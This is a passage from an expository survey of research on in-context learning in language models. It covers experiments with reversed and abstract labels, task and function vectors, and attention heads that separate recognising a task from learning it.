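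Numbers and letters worked better as labels than symbols such as "@" and "#", perhaps because they are more common as labels in ordinary text. Among GPT-3 models, accuracy on abstract labels rose more steeply with model size for sentiment analysis than for the harder task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

The flat line for random labels is weaker evidence than it looks. Random labels measure recognition alone only if the model ignores how inputs and labels are paired. A model that also learns from the pairs will pick up some of the errors, which lowers its score. Recognition might therefore improve with size while the harm from random labels grows at about the same rate, keeping the score flat. Kossen and colleagues' finding that larger models react more to random labels makes this a real possibility. The rise with abstract labels doesn't have this problem, although the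 two conditions differ in their templates as well as their labels.

### Reversed labels

Reversing the labels makes the demonstrations contradict what the model learned in pretraining. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed a growing share of the labels in six two-label tasks. They used 16 demonstrations per label and scored the answers against the true labels. A model with 90% accuracy would stay at 90% if it ignored the reversal and drop to 10% if it followed it completely.

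When every demonstrated label was reversed, accuracy fell only slightly in small models, often staying above 50%, but fell far below 50% in the largest models. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 went from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it gave the reversed label in more than three quarters of cases. Wei and colleagues conclude that the ability to override prior knowledge emerges as models grow. This isn't obvious in advance, because a larger model might also have stronger prior knowledge to override.

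But size can't be the whole explanation. The accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights, fell to chance but not below it. Wei and colleagues therefore count it among the "small" models, although it is larger than PaLM-62B, a Google model from the same study. The size of text-davinci-002 and some details of its training aren't public.

Instruction tuning had mixed effects. With every label reversed, some models in the PaLM family went as low as 31% accuracy, but none of their instruction-tuned versions fell clearly below 50%. The same tuning improved accuracy with the unrelated labels "Foo" and "Bar", by 9.6 points in the smallest model, which has 8 billion weights. Tuning seems to have made models rely more on both the demonstrated pairs and the meanings of the label words, and to have left them relying mainly on the meanings when the two conflicted. But text-davinci-002,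 which was also tuned to follow instructions, readily followed reversed labels, so the effect may depend on the kind of tuning.

The experiments with "Foo" and "Bar" otherwise agree with Pan and colleagues' results on abstract labels. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones when meaningless words replaced the labels. On one dataset, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored near chance with 8 and 62 billion weights and well above chance with 540 billion.

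The effect of size may mean that larger models are easier to mislead. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) gives a theoretical account in which smaller models concentrate on the most important hidden features, while larger ones cover more features and so are more affected by noise in the labels. On this account, larger models follow wrong labels as a side effect of using more of the prompt. That is a strength if the user intends the wrong labels as a rule to follow, but not if they are mistakes.

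### Limits on overriding prior knowledge

Kossen and colleagues also reversed labels, and they disagree with Wei and colleagues about both small and large models. They scored answers against the reversed labels and found that even models with 7 billion weights could do better than guessing, so small models don't ignore the reversal. But larger models didn't fully adopt it. Their probabilities remained more evenly spread over the labels than with ordinary demonstrations, and this difference levelled off above zero as more demonstrations were added. The researchers conclude that demonstrations can't remove the effect of label relationships learned in pretraining.

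Telling the model that the labels were reversed helped at first, but it made no further difference with many demonstrations. Models learned more slowly with the arbitrary labels A and B than with ordinary labels, but faster than with reversed ones. It didn't matter which of the two letters stood for "positive". One would expect this order of learning speeds if prior knowledge helps with ordinary labels, is absent for arbitrary ones and gets in the way with reversed ones.

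Another test changed the rule partway through the prompt. One prompt gave ordinary demonstrations followed by the same number of reversed ones, a second gave the reversed ones first, and a third alternated between the two. All three contained equal evidence for each rule, but the models' predictions favoured whichever rule came last. A reversed example therefore has more influence near the query than at the start, whereas order would not matter to a learner that treated all its data alike.

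The levelling-off may depend on how many examples fit in the prompt. Kossen and colleagues could test only as many as their models' input limits allowed. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) reports that later models can take in hundreds or thousands of demonstrations, and that Agarwal and colleagues (2024) and others found substantial improvements over few-shot prompts on various tasks. A plateau in a shorter prompt may therefore not be permanent. But better performance on a task doesn't establish that a model has adopted a rule that contradicts its prior knowledge.

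### Small models and an override rate of zero

In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) draws the strongest negative conclusion, that few-shot prompts can't change what label words mean to models with 1 to 12 billion weights. He tested eight such models on eight classification tasks, using at most eight demonstrations, and reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero when the labels were reversed.

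The rate could not have been anything else. Krishna Kumar defines it as the probability that a prediction matches both the true label and the label that the reversed demonstrations call for:

$$P\big(\hat{y} = y^* \ \text{and}\ \hat{y} = \phi(y^*)\big)$$

Here $y^*$ is the true label and $\phi$ is the rule that reverses it. If the true label is "positive", the reversed one is "negative", and no answer can be both. The same holds for the tasks with three labels, where the rule changes each label to the next. A model that followed the reversed rule perfectly would also score zero.

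Krishna Kumar also reports a better measure, which is how often the answers match the reversed labels. The table gives this rate for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on the five two-label tasks. The figures without demonstrations follow from the model's zero-shot accuracy, since an answer that isn't the true label must be the reversed one.

| Task | Reversed label without demonstrations | Reversed label after eight reversed demonstrations |
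|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, short sentences (SST-2) | 9.6% | 52.6% |
| Sentiment, full reviews (IMDB) | 7.6% | 51.6% |
| Hate speech (ETHOS) | 33.6% | 46.3% |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 30.8% | 55.3% |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 59.4% | 28.4% |

In sentiment analysis, eight examples with reversed labels cut a model's accuracy from about 90% to about 50%. This is a large effect, but the accuracy of a model that had adopted the reversed rule would fall well below 50%. The result resembles what Wei and colleagues saw in the largest GPT-3 model, where the demonstrations cancelled the model's prior knowledge without replacing it.

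On the duplicate questions, by contrast, the reversed demonstrations raised accuracy from 40.6% to 71.6%, not far below the 78.4% the model reached with correct ones. The wrong answers apparently helped the model do the ordinary task, perhaps by showing it the format or by correcting a bias towards one of the labels.

The effect of reversed labels also hadn't clearly reached its limit at eight examples. One reversed example lowered accuracy in sentiment analysis by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered it by more than 40. In Bigelow and colleagues' experiments, which allowed more demonstrations, the same Llama model did adopt permuted labels for financial news. Krishna Kumar's prompts also began with an instruction to classify the sentiment of the review, so the model had to go against that instruction as well as its prior knowledge. His results show that eight examples don't reliably reverse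 a small model's answers under these conditions, but they don't show that prompts can't do it.

### Models without attention

Transformers use attention to carry information from the demonstrations to the query. State-space models instead keep a running summary of the text and update it at each token, and hybrid models combine the two methods. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (Wang, Tse and Zhu, 2025) compared three transformers, two state-space models (Mamba and Mamba2) and two hybrids (Hymba and Zamba2), all with 1 to 1.5 billion weights.

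They first varied the share of correct labels on 16 classification datasets adapted from Min and colleagues. All seven models were sensitive to this share, which contradicts Min and colleagues' original finding. When no more than a quarter of the labels were correct, adding demonstrations made the answers worse. When three quarters were correct, adding demonstrations helped every model except Mamba2 and Zamba2, which gained little even when every label was correct.

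The researchers then reversed the labels consistently and scored the answers against the reversed rule. All seven models did better than they had without demonstrations, and the transformers gained most as the number of examples grew. Wang, Tse and Zhu conclude that every model could learn associations absent from its training.

Their measure doesn't quite support this. On a two-label task, a model that is right 70% of the time without demonstrations scores only 30% against reversed labels. If reversed demonstrations just make its answers random, its score rises to 50%, a gain of 20 points without any learning. The gain could also grow with the number of examples, as the answers become more random. Only above-chance accuracy against the reversed labels would show that a model had adopted the new rule. The experiment does show that small models and models without attention can also be sensitive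 to wrong labels.

### Is learning a symbol a form of recognition?

Accuracy with abstract labels is the best evidence in these experiments that language models learn from the demonstrated pairs of inputs and labels. Pan and colleagues concede that the model could still be recognising the task if it already knows the categories and only has to find out which symbol stands for each one.

Two known categories and two symbols can be paired in only two ways, so the demonstrations have to supply only one bit of information, and one reliable example is enough. Six categories and six symbols can be paired in 720 ways, which requires about nine and a half bits. The demonstrations don't have to teach the model the boundaries between the categories in either case.

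Davinci and OPT-66B may have needed 16 examples to match their performance with correct labels because they had to learn more than which symbol goes with which class, which is only one bit. They may also have had to work out which distinction the symbols stand for, since film reviews differ in tone, length, genre and many other respects. Suppose, for illustration, that a model knows 500 ways to divide the reviews in two. Each division can be labelled in two ways, which gives 1,000 possible labellings. Each label provides at most one bit, so identifying the right labelling takes at least ten examples. Fewer could be enough if the reviews themselves suggest sentiment. The slow rise in performance is therefore compatible with the model recognising a task it already knows and learning which symbol names which class.

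However, a model needs the pairs both to choose a distinction and to attach symbols to it, so a model that does this fails Pan and colleagues' test for pure recognition. Calling it recognition anyway widens the term to cover much of what most people would call learning, as happened with Hahn and Goyal's theory of reusable parts. The objection is right about what the demonstrations teach in these experiments, but it does not show that models cannot learn anything else.

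The same problem arises with reversed labels. A model that labels sentiment as usual and then swaps the answers has learned only one bit of information. Yet models do worse with reversed labels than with abstract ones, which suggests that reversed labels are harder because the model must override the words' usual meanings, not because there is more to learn.

To avoid the objection, a task would need categories whose boundary the model doesn't already know under any name. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) describes "real learning" in similar terms, as inferring a function from a continuous or combinatorial class rather than picking one from a fixed set of pretrained skills. Experimenters could choose such a boundary at random after the model's training had ended.

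Wei and colleagues came close to this with points that were each described by 16 whole numbers between 1 and 1,000. The model saw 16 points on each side of an unstated linear boundary and had to say which side a new point was on. The largest Codex model, from a family that OpenAI trained on code, beat guessing by 19 percentage points, and smaller ones by at most 9. The demonstrations have to supply much more information here than in sentiment analysis, because a linear boundary can divide 32 points in 16 dimensions in about 2.7 billion ways, unless the points happen to line up.

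Even this kind of test needs precautions. Points close to each other are usually on the same side of the boundary, so a model could beat guessing by copying the label of the nearest demonstration. The experimenters would have to compare the model with a program that does this, or choose queries far from all the demonstrations. The rule should also give some of the numbers positive weight and others negative, or the model could do fairly well by treating points with large numbers as one category. Finally, shuffling the labels among the demonstrations should bring accuracy down to chance, since only the pairing of points with labels should reveal the answer.

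Kossen and colleagues tried a task closer to ordinary language. Two of them took private messages they had sent each other and asked models who had written each one. The messages were unpublished, so the training text could not have shown who wrote which message. All the Llama 2 models and almost every other model they tested did better than guessing, and performance improved with model size and the number of demonstrations.

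The models must have used the pairs to do this. But they may have relied on familiar differences, such as message length or formality, and learned from the demonstrations only which writer tended to be longer or more formal. This is less likely with the arbitrary rules in Liu and colleagues' experiments, since no ordinary category would match them.

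## Function vectors and task vectors

Changing the labels shows how a model's answers depend on its demonstrations, but not what the model does with them internally. If the model condenses the demonstrations into a representation of the task, copying that representation into the model as it processes a prompt without demonstrations should make it do the task anyway. In 2023, two groups reported that this works for many simple tasks. One copied a whole hidden state, which it called a task vector. The other added up the outputs of a few attention heads and called the sum a function vector.

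### Moving a hidden state to another prompt

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", where the right answer is "Yellow". They proposed that the model works in two stages. The first $L$ layers condense the demonstrations $S$ into a vector $\theta$ at the last arrow, and the remaining layers apply that vector to the query $x$:

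$$T([S, x]) \approx f(x;\ \theta(S))$$

Here $T$ is the whole model's answer and $f$ is the work of the later layers.

An ordinary run cannot test this, because every layer can attend to both the demonstrations and the query. Hendel and colleagues therefore extracted $\theta$ from a prompt with the demonstrations and an unrelated query, such as "Plum", so that $\theta$ could not contain anything about corn. They then gave the model only "Corn →" and overwrote the arrow's hidden state at layer $L$ with $\theta$. The later layers could still attend to "Corn", but this prompt contained no demonstrations.

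They tried this at different layers on 18 tasks with one-token answers, using seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion weights. Accuracy peaked at an intermediate layer, which was similar across model sizes. A likely reason is that in early layers the arrow's hidden state does not yet contain enough information from the demonstrations, while in late layers it is already turning into an answer about plums.

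With a task vector at the best layer, the models kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy they had with demonstrations. With neither a vector nor demonstrations, they kept only 10 to 20%. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as successfully formed if it beats the zero-shot prompt and comes close to the prompt with demonstrations. Most of these tasks meet that standard, but some don't. On English-to-Spanish translation, for example, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model scored 10% with a zero-shot prompt, 26% with the vector and 76% with demonstrations.

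Hendel and colleagues also inserted a vector for one task into a prompt that demonstrated another. When the demonstrations turned verbs into the past tense and the vector came from a task that added "-ing", the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, the output matched the vector's task 77% and 78% of the time. The later layers could still attend to the demonstrations in these prompts, but the output mostly depended on the vector.

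Converting a task vector into scores over the vocabulary sometimes reveals the task's name. For translation from French in LLaMA-13B, the highest-scoring words included "English" and "translate", neither of which was in the prompt. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, the highest-scoring words for the same task were only common ones such as "in" and "and", yet the vector raised accuracy from 14% to 68%. Zhao and colleagues measure recognition by checking for a word that names the task, so they could miss a task that the model represents well.

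### Building a vector from attention heads

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd, Li and colleagues began with a similar experiment. They averaged the hidden state at the last token over many antonym prompts and added the average to a zero-shot prompt at layer 12 of GPT-J. The model then produced antonyms 24.3% of the time. To get a stronger effect, they looked for the attention heads that carry information about the task.

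Take the prompt "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", which should lead to "dirty". The researchers collected many such prompts $P$ that GPT-J answered correctly. For each attention head $h$, they averaged its output at the last token:

$$\bar{a}_h = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} a_h(p)$$

Next they shuffled the demonstrated answers, giving prompts such as "hot → small, big → cold, clean →". In a shuffled prompt $\tilde{p}$, the pairs no longer show the relation, so the model gives "dirty" a lower probability. They ran the model on this prompt again, replacing the output of one head with its average from the intact prompts, and measured how far the probability of the right answer $y$ recovered:

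$$\text{effect}(h, \tilde{p}) = P(y \mid \tilde{p},\ a_h := \bar{a}_h) - P(y \mid \tilde{p})$$

If the probability of "dirty" rose from 0.10 to 0.25, for example, the head's effect on that prompt would be 0.15. They averaged the effects over prompts and over all their tasks, and kept the heads with the highest averages. GPT-J has 448 heads, of which they kept 10. They kept 20 in Llama 2 with 7 billion weights and 100 of the 5,120 in the version with 70 billion. Finally, they added up the selected heads' average outputs on antonym prompts:

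$$v = \sum_{h \in A} \bar{a}_h$$

Here $A$ is the set of selected heads. A function vector for another task uses the same heads' average outputs on that task. The heads attend mainly to the demonstrated answers, as induction heads would in these prompts, but not all of them behave like induction heads on other prompts.

Todd and colleagues added the vector to the last token's hidden state about a third of the way through the model. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks: antonyms, capital letters, capital cities, English-to-French translation, past tenses and plurals. It covers only queries that the model answered correctly with ten intact demonstrations, so accuracy with those demonstrations would be 100%.

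| Model | Zero-shot | Zero-shot with vector | Shuffled answers | Shuffled answers with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion weights) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

Adding the average hidden state instead raised GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy to only 9.5%. The vector works better in a shuffled prompt than in an empty one, probably because the shuffled demonstrations still supply the format and a list of typical answers.

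The vectors also worked in prompts with other layouts. Across 20 templates with different wording and punctuation around the inputs and answers, they raised GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy from 6.2% to 40.0%, although results varied considerably between templates. In ordinary prose they worked about as well as in the original zero-shot prompts. In the prompt 'The word "x", means', where x is the query word, the antonym vector raised the share of completions containing the antonym from 1.5% to 55.2%. With the English-to-French vector, GPT-J sometimes went on to translate the rest of the sentence.

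Function vectors carry more than a list of likely answers, although the answers account for much of the effect in some tasks. Some vectors do decode to such a list, such as the one for capital cities, which gives "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris". To test whether the list was enough, the researchers built new vectors that decoded to the same top 100 words. The rebuilt vector scored 4.8% on antonyms, compared with 48.2% for the original, and 58.1% on capital cities, compared with 83.2%. In Yang and colleagues' narrow sense, recognition covers only the set of answers, so function vectors carry more than recognition.

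Todd and colleagues could sometimes combine vectors by adding and subtracting them. They took the vector for copying the last item in a list, added the one for naming the capital of the first country and subtracted the one for copying the first item. The combined vector made GPT-J name the capital of the last country 60% of the time, compared with 32% when it had ten demonstrations of that task. The same arithmetic failed for translating the last word into French, where GPT-J scored 6% with the combined vector and 45% with demonstrations.

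### Why a vector can fail when demonstrations succeed

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that an inserted task vector acts like a single demonstration, formed by blending the original ones. They derive this for simplified transformers with linear attention that solve regression problems. In a layer of this kind, the demonstrations act together as a matrix that turns inputs into answers. If $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the vectors for the $i$-th input and answer, then, apart from a constant factor, the matrix is

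$$W = \sum_i y_i x_i^\top$$

A task vector replaces the separate pairs with one blended pair, in which demonstration $i$ has weight $\beta_i$:

$$W_{\text{blend}} = \Big(\sum_i \beta_i y_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i \beta_i x_i\Big)^\top$$

This second matrix has rank one, so its output lies along the same line for every input. A mapping whose outputs span more than one direction has a higher rank, so a single blended pair cannot reproduce it.

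Swapping the case of letters is a mapping of this kind. The model must turn "a" into "A" and "A" into "a". Let "a" be the vector $(1, 0)$ and "A" be $(0, 1)$. With both demonstrations kept separate,

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

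This matrix swaps the two letters correctly. If we blend the demonstrations equally, the input and the answer both become $(0.5, 0.5)$, and the resulting matrix gives $(0.25, 0.25)$ for either letter, which is a tie. Unequal weights don't help. If the first demonstration has weight 0.8 and the second 0.2, the matrix gives $(0.16, 0.64)$ for "a" and $(0.04, 0.16)$ for "A". The capital scores higher both times, so the matrix is right only for "a".

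Dong and colleagues tested this prediction on LLaMA-7B with ten demonstrations. They first ran each mapping in one direction, then in reverse, then mixed the two directions in one prompt:

| Task | One direction: demonstrations / vector | Reverse: demonstrations / vector | Both directions mixed: demonstrations / vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case to upper case | 100% / 91% | 100% / 99% | 100% / 55% |
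| English to Italian | 84% / 78% | 82% / 74% | 70% / 47% |
| Present tense to "-ing" form | 99% / 95% | 100% / 97% | 80% / 41% |

In the letter task, the vector usually produced the right letter but not reliably in the right case. The proof has two exceptions: mappings that leave the input unchanged and mappings that reverse its sign. Copying fits the first, and the vector scored 98% on it. Antonyms may roughly fit the second, and the vector scored 73% on them, compared with 83% for demonstrations.

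The prediction succeeded, but the result has another possible explanation. Hendel and colleagues' method extracts the vector while the model is processing an unrelated query. In the letter task, that query is either a small letter or a capital, so the vector may encode the direction of conversion for that query. Such a vector would also be right about half the time. Comparing vectors extracted with small letters and with capitals could separate the two explanations.

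In LLaMA-13B, a task vector did better than a single real demonstration in four of five groups of tasks, scoring 74% against 58% in translation, for example. If it acts like one demonstration, then, it acts like an unusually good one. Dong and colleagues also inserted a different vector at every arrow of a prompt with four demonstrations. On mappings that run in both directions, this raised accuracy from 67% to 73%, compared with 70% for a single vector.

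A blended demonstration may not explain why some other tasks fail. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, tested Google's Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights. On 12 of 14 simple tasks, vectors from prompts with more demonstrations worked better, and they recovered a fairly steady share of the accuracy that the demonstrations gave. The exceptions were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words. The models clearly improved at counting with more demonstrations, but vectors from prompts with 32 demonstrations recovered less than half of the accuracy that the demonstrations gave. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, which one vector at one layer may not trigger.

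Vectors also work poorly for identifying the scope of a negation. In "I do not call customer service often", the scope of "not" is "call customer service often". Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, extracted both kinds of vector from GPT-J and from a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights. Accuracy with the vectors reached about 90% in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3 for picking out the negating word. It was between 0 and 50% for identifying the scope, depending on the format of the answer, even though they used only sentences that the model had answered correctly with ten demonstrations.

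On the scope task, task vectors worked better than function vectors and tended to be more effective at later layers. Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest this may be because a task vector replaces the existing hidden state, erasing what earlier layers have computed, whereas a function vector is only added to it.

### Where in the prompt the vector forms

Li and colleagues also looked for transferable vectors at other tokens. Their prompts put "Q:" before each input and "A:" before each answer. Vectors from the colon after "A" made the model do the task. Vectors from the other template tokens had almost no effect on most tasks when inserted at the matching position in a zero-shot prompt.

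Yet information about the task was present at nearly all these tokens. The simple linear classifiers that Li and colleagues trained to identify the task from a hidden state were almost always right, even at tokens whose hidden states did not transfer. Differences in vocabulary explain some of this success, but the classifiers also did well on a set of tasks that shared a vocabulary. The models thus seem to encode the task throughout the prompt, while a representation that can start the task seems to form only when it is needed. Reading a task from a hidden state is therefore weaker evidence than transferring it.

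A vector may also affect only part of the answer. When each answer had several words produced by different tasks, the vector from the colon helped the models produce the first word and then lost its effect. The models formed representations of the later tasks at the commas between the words.

### Instructions, languages and question formats

If a function vector represents the task itself, an instruction should produce roughly the same vector as demonstrations do. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) compared the two on 50 tasks. An instruction such as "Map a country to its capital city" has no answers to shuffle, so they replaced it with uninformative text of similar probability: sentences from Wikipedia, sequences of tokens sampled from the model, or instructions for other tasks. They selected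 20 heads in the same way as Todd and colleagues. In the best models, the resulting vectors raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50%.

The top 20 attention heads for instructions and for demonstrations were mostly different, with only 4 in common in Llama 3.1 8B and 7 in Llama 3.2 3B. The overlap is still larger than chance would produce, since two random sets of 20 from the 8B model's 1,024 heads would usually share one or none.

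Adding both vectors generally worked better than adding either alone, which suggests that they carry different information. But for some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit may come simply from a stronger intervention. Vectors from instructions worked much better in models tuned after pretraining than in base models, while vectors from demonstrations worked in both. In three base models, an instruction vector taken from the tuned version raised accuracy nearly as much as it did in the tuned version, but this approach had little effect in the Llama 3.2 models. Davidson and colleagues suggest that working out a task from demonstrations is more basic to language models than following instructions.

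A function vector also depends on the form of the question. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) gave two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen 2.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, demonstrations of seven relations, including antonyms and plurals. The demonstrations were open questions in English, open questions involving French or Spanish, or multiple-choice questions. For the same relation, function vectors from open and multiple-choice questions were nearly orthogonal. In the largest Llama model, vectors for different relations in the same type of question had an average similarity of 0.90, where 1 means the same direction.

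This seems compatible with the success of function vectors across Todd and colleagues' 20 templates, because those templates changed only the wording and punctuation around open questions, a much smaller change than moving to multiple choice.

Opiełka and colleagues then searched for heads that represent a relation in the same way whatever the format. For each head, they measured how similar its outputs were for every pair drawn from 1,050 prompts, and checked whether pairs showing the same relation were more similar than other pairs. They summed the outputs of the best heads to make a "concept vector". In all four models, none of the top five heads for concept vectors was among the top five for function vectors. The two top-20 sets shared between zero and four heads.

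To compare their effects, the researchers mixed antonyms with translations into French in one prompt and ended with "salty". Without intervention, the largest Llama model favoured the French translation, and gave "sweet" a probability of only 2%. The table shows what happened when they added antonym vectors taken from different formats:

| Source of the antonym vector | Main effect of the function vector | Main effect of the concept vector |
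|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet" rose by 56 points | "sweet" rose by 49 points |
| Open questions in French | Beginnings of French antonyms rose by 31 and 27 points | "sweet" rose by 54 points |
| Multiple choice in English | An opening bracket rose by 53 points | "sweet" rose by 35 points |

The function vector reproduces the format of its source along with the relation, while the concept vector mostly leaves the format out. However, concept vectors could only strengthen a task already present in the prompt, and they had hardly any effect on zero-shot prompts. So in these experiments, the heads that represent a relation most abstractly are not the ones that make the model perform it.

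### Heads that oppose the right answer

Todd and colleagues selected the heads with the largest positive effects, so their method misses heads that use the demonstrations but favour the wrong answer. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, looked for both positive and negative effects in three small Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion weights. Each prompt contained four pairs of digits, with each pair labelled A or B according to a hidden rule. One rule labelled a pair A if its digits added up to more than 7.

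Wang first looked for heads whose contribution to the answer depended on the demonstrated labels, then changed the rule but kept the query the same to see which answer each head favoured. Across six settings (two families of rules in three models), Wang counted 54 cases of a head that supported the right answer ("writers") and 27 of a head that opposed it ("cancellers"). Removing the cancellers raised accuracy on new prompts by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six settings. Removing the writers lowered it by 0.6 to 23.4 points.

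The two groups of heads can hide each other's effects. In one setting, removing the writers lowered the log odds of the right answer by 0.25, and removing the cancellers raised them by 0.29. Removing both barely changed the log odds, so an experimenter who ran only that test might have concluded that none of these heads mattered. The roles also depend on the task, since one group of heads that acted as cancellers on the digit rules supported the right answer on antonym prompts.

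These models did poorly on the digit tasks, however. In the setting just described, accuracy was 54.6% before Wang removed the cancellers and 61.4% afterwards. Guessing between two equally common labels gives 50%. Replacing the cancellers with their average outputs also gave less consistent results than removing them, changing accuracy by between −0.2 and +7.4 points. We don't yet know whether larger models that do such tasks well also contain heads that oppose the right answer.

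### A pointer or a summary?

Todd and colleagues compare a function vector to a function reference in programming, a short address that lets a program run a procedure stored elsewhere. This comparison fits task recognition. Hendel and colleagues instead describe a task vector as the output of a learning algorithm that uses the demonstrations as training data, which fits task learning.

The knowledge these vectors draw on must often come from pretraining, since a few demonstrations cannot supply the capital of a country or the translation of a word that they don't include. But the experimenters chose these tasks because models already do them well. Experiments on only familiar tasks may find vectors that point to knowledge the model already has, even if the model can also store new mappings in such vectors.

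A model could summarise a mapping it had just learned in one short vector, and moving that vector to another prompt would work just as well as moving a pointer to a mapping the model already knew. Each hidden state in GPT-J contains 4,096 numbers, while 20 numbers fully define each of the linear functions that Garg and colleagues' network learned from its prompts. Gibson and colleagues' stripped-down network even read the statistics of new chains from such a vector.

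A single vector could also do both. If the film prompt used the labels 1 and 0, its vector could direct the model to what it has already learned about praise and complaint, and also encode that 1 stands for praise.

Todd and colleagues' results with shuffled prompts rule out pure recognition in Pan and colleagues' sense, at least for these tasks, because shuffling changes only how inputs and outputs are paired, and it made GPT-J much less accurate. The selected heads are those that best restore the lost accuracy, so their outputs must depend on the pairing. But the model may use the pairs only to distinguish antonyms from other relations it has already learned, which is consistent with the Bayesian account.

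The dependence on format is evidence against a simple version of the pointer idea, in which each task has a single address that every kind of prompt leads to. The same ability could still have several addresses. Opiełka and colleagues reserve the word "pointer" for concept vectors and think that function vectors store content directly. The failures are just as hard to interpret. A vector should work as well as the demonstrations whether it is a complete pointer to a stored procedure for swapping case or a complete summary of a newly learned rule, so its failure doesn't favor either explanation. Counting is also a familiar task, so we can't assume that the tasks on which the vectors fail are the ones a model has to learn.

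Testing a model on a random boundary between two groups of points, chosen after its training has ended, would also give a clearer answer here. If a vector extracted from labelled points made the model classify new points correctly in a prompt without demonstrations, the vector would have to contain the boundary, because the weights don't already contain it. If the vector failed although the demonstrations worked, the model might still have learned the boundary but spread it over several tokens or layers, or it might have used the demonstrations again for each new point.

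## Attention heads for recognition and for learning

A function vector is the sum of the outputs of several attention heads, so it can combine two effects. Some heads may make all the allowed answers more likely than other words, while others may make the right answer more likely than the wrong ones. In the film prompt, the first effect puts "positive" and "negative" ahead of words such as "film", and the second puts "negative" ahead of "positive". Yang and colleagues scored every head for both effects, then removed the highest-scoring heads to see what failed. They call the heads that scored highest for the first effect task recognition heads, and those that scored highest for the second task learning heads.

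### Two scores for each head

A language model has a fixed vector for each token in its vocabulary. To score a token as the next word, it multiplies each number in the final hidden state by the matching number in the token's vector and adds the results. Since the hidden state is a sum that includes every attention head's output, each head adds its own amount to every token's score.

The vectors of the label words span a space, which is a plane when there are two labels. The recognition score of a head is the length of the part of its output $a$ that lies in this space:

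$$R(a) = \|\mathrm{Proj}_C\, a\|$$

The learning score measures how far that part points towards the right label $y^*$ and away from the wrong ones:

$$L(a) = \frac{1}{R(a)} \cdot \frac{1}{|C|-1}\sum_{y' \neq y^*} a^\top (u_{y^*} - u_{y'})$$

Here $C$ is the label space and $u_y$ is the vector of label $y$.

For a small invented example, let a hidden state have three numbers, and let the vectors of "positive", "negative" and "film" be $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. The hidden state then lists the three words' scores directly. A recognition head adds $(3,3,0)$ and a learning head adds $(-1,1,0)$:

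| Hidden state | "positive" | "negative" | "film" | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before either head | 1 | 1 | 3 | "film" |
| With the recognition head only | 4 | 4 | 3 | the two labels tie |
| With the learning head only | 0 | 2 | 3 | "film" |
| With both | 3 | 5 | 3 | "negative" |

The recognition head reduces the angle between the hidden state and the plane of the labels from 65 to 28 degrees. The learning head then barely changes that angle, but it turns the state 14 degrees towards "negative" within the plane. The recognition head has $R = 4.2$ and $L = 0$, while the learning head has $R = 1.4$ and $L = 1.4$, the highest learning score possible here.

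Neither score measures how much a head matters. A head that added $(-3,-3,0)$ would have the same recognition score as the one above, although it would make both labels less likely. A head that added only $(-0.01, 0.01, 0)$ would have the highest learning score but almost no effect.

A simpler method would pick the heads that raise the right label most. In the example, this would choose the recognition head, which raises "negative" by 3, over the learning head, which raises it by 1. Yang and colleagues found the same problem in practice, as most of the "learning heads" the simpler method picked were recognition heads by the team's own score.

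### What fails without them

The experiments used six models with 3 to 34 billion weights, from the Llama 3, Qwen and Yi families, and prompts with eight demonstrations. Of the seven datasets, two covered sentiment, one covered question type, one covered subjectivity, and three covered whether one sentence followed from another. For each dataset, the researchers scored the heads on 50 prompts and removed the top 3% of each kind, about 30 of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3 8B.

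The researchers measured both accuracy and the share of answers inside the label set. Accuracy cannot exceed this share, because an answer outside the set is always wrong. In Llama 3 8B, removing the recognition heads cut the share from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy also fell sharply. Removing the learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30% but the share by only about 10%, so the model still mostly answered with a label but often chose the wrong one. The other models showed a similar pattern, as did Llama 3 8B when the researchers removed anywhere from 1 to 10% of the heads.

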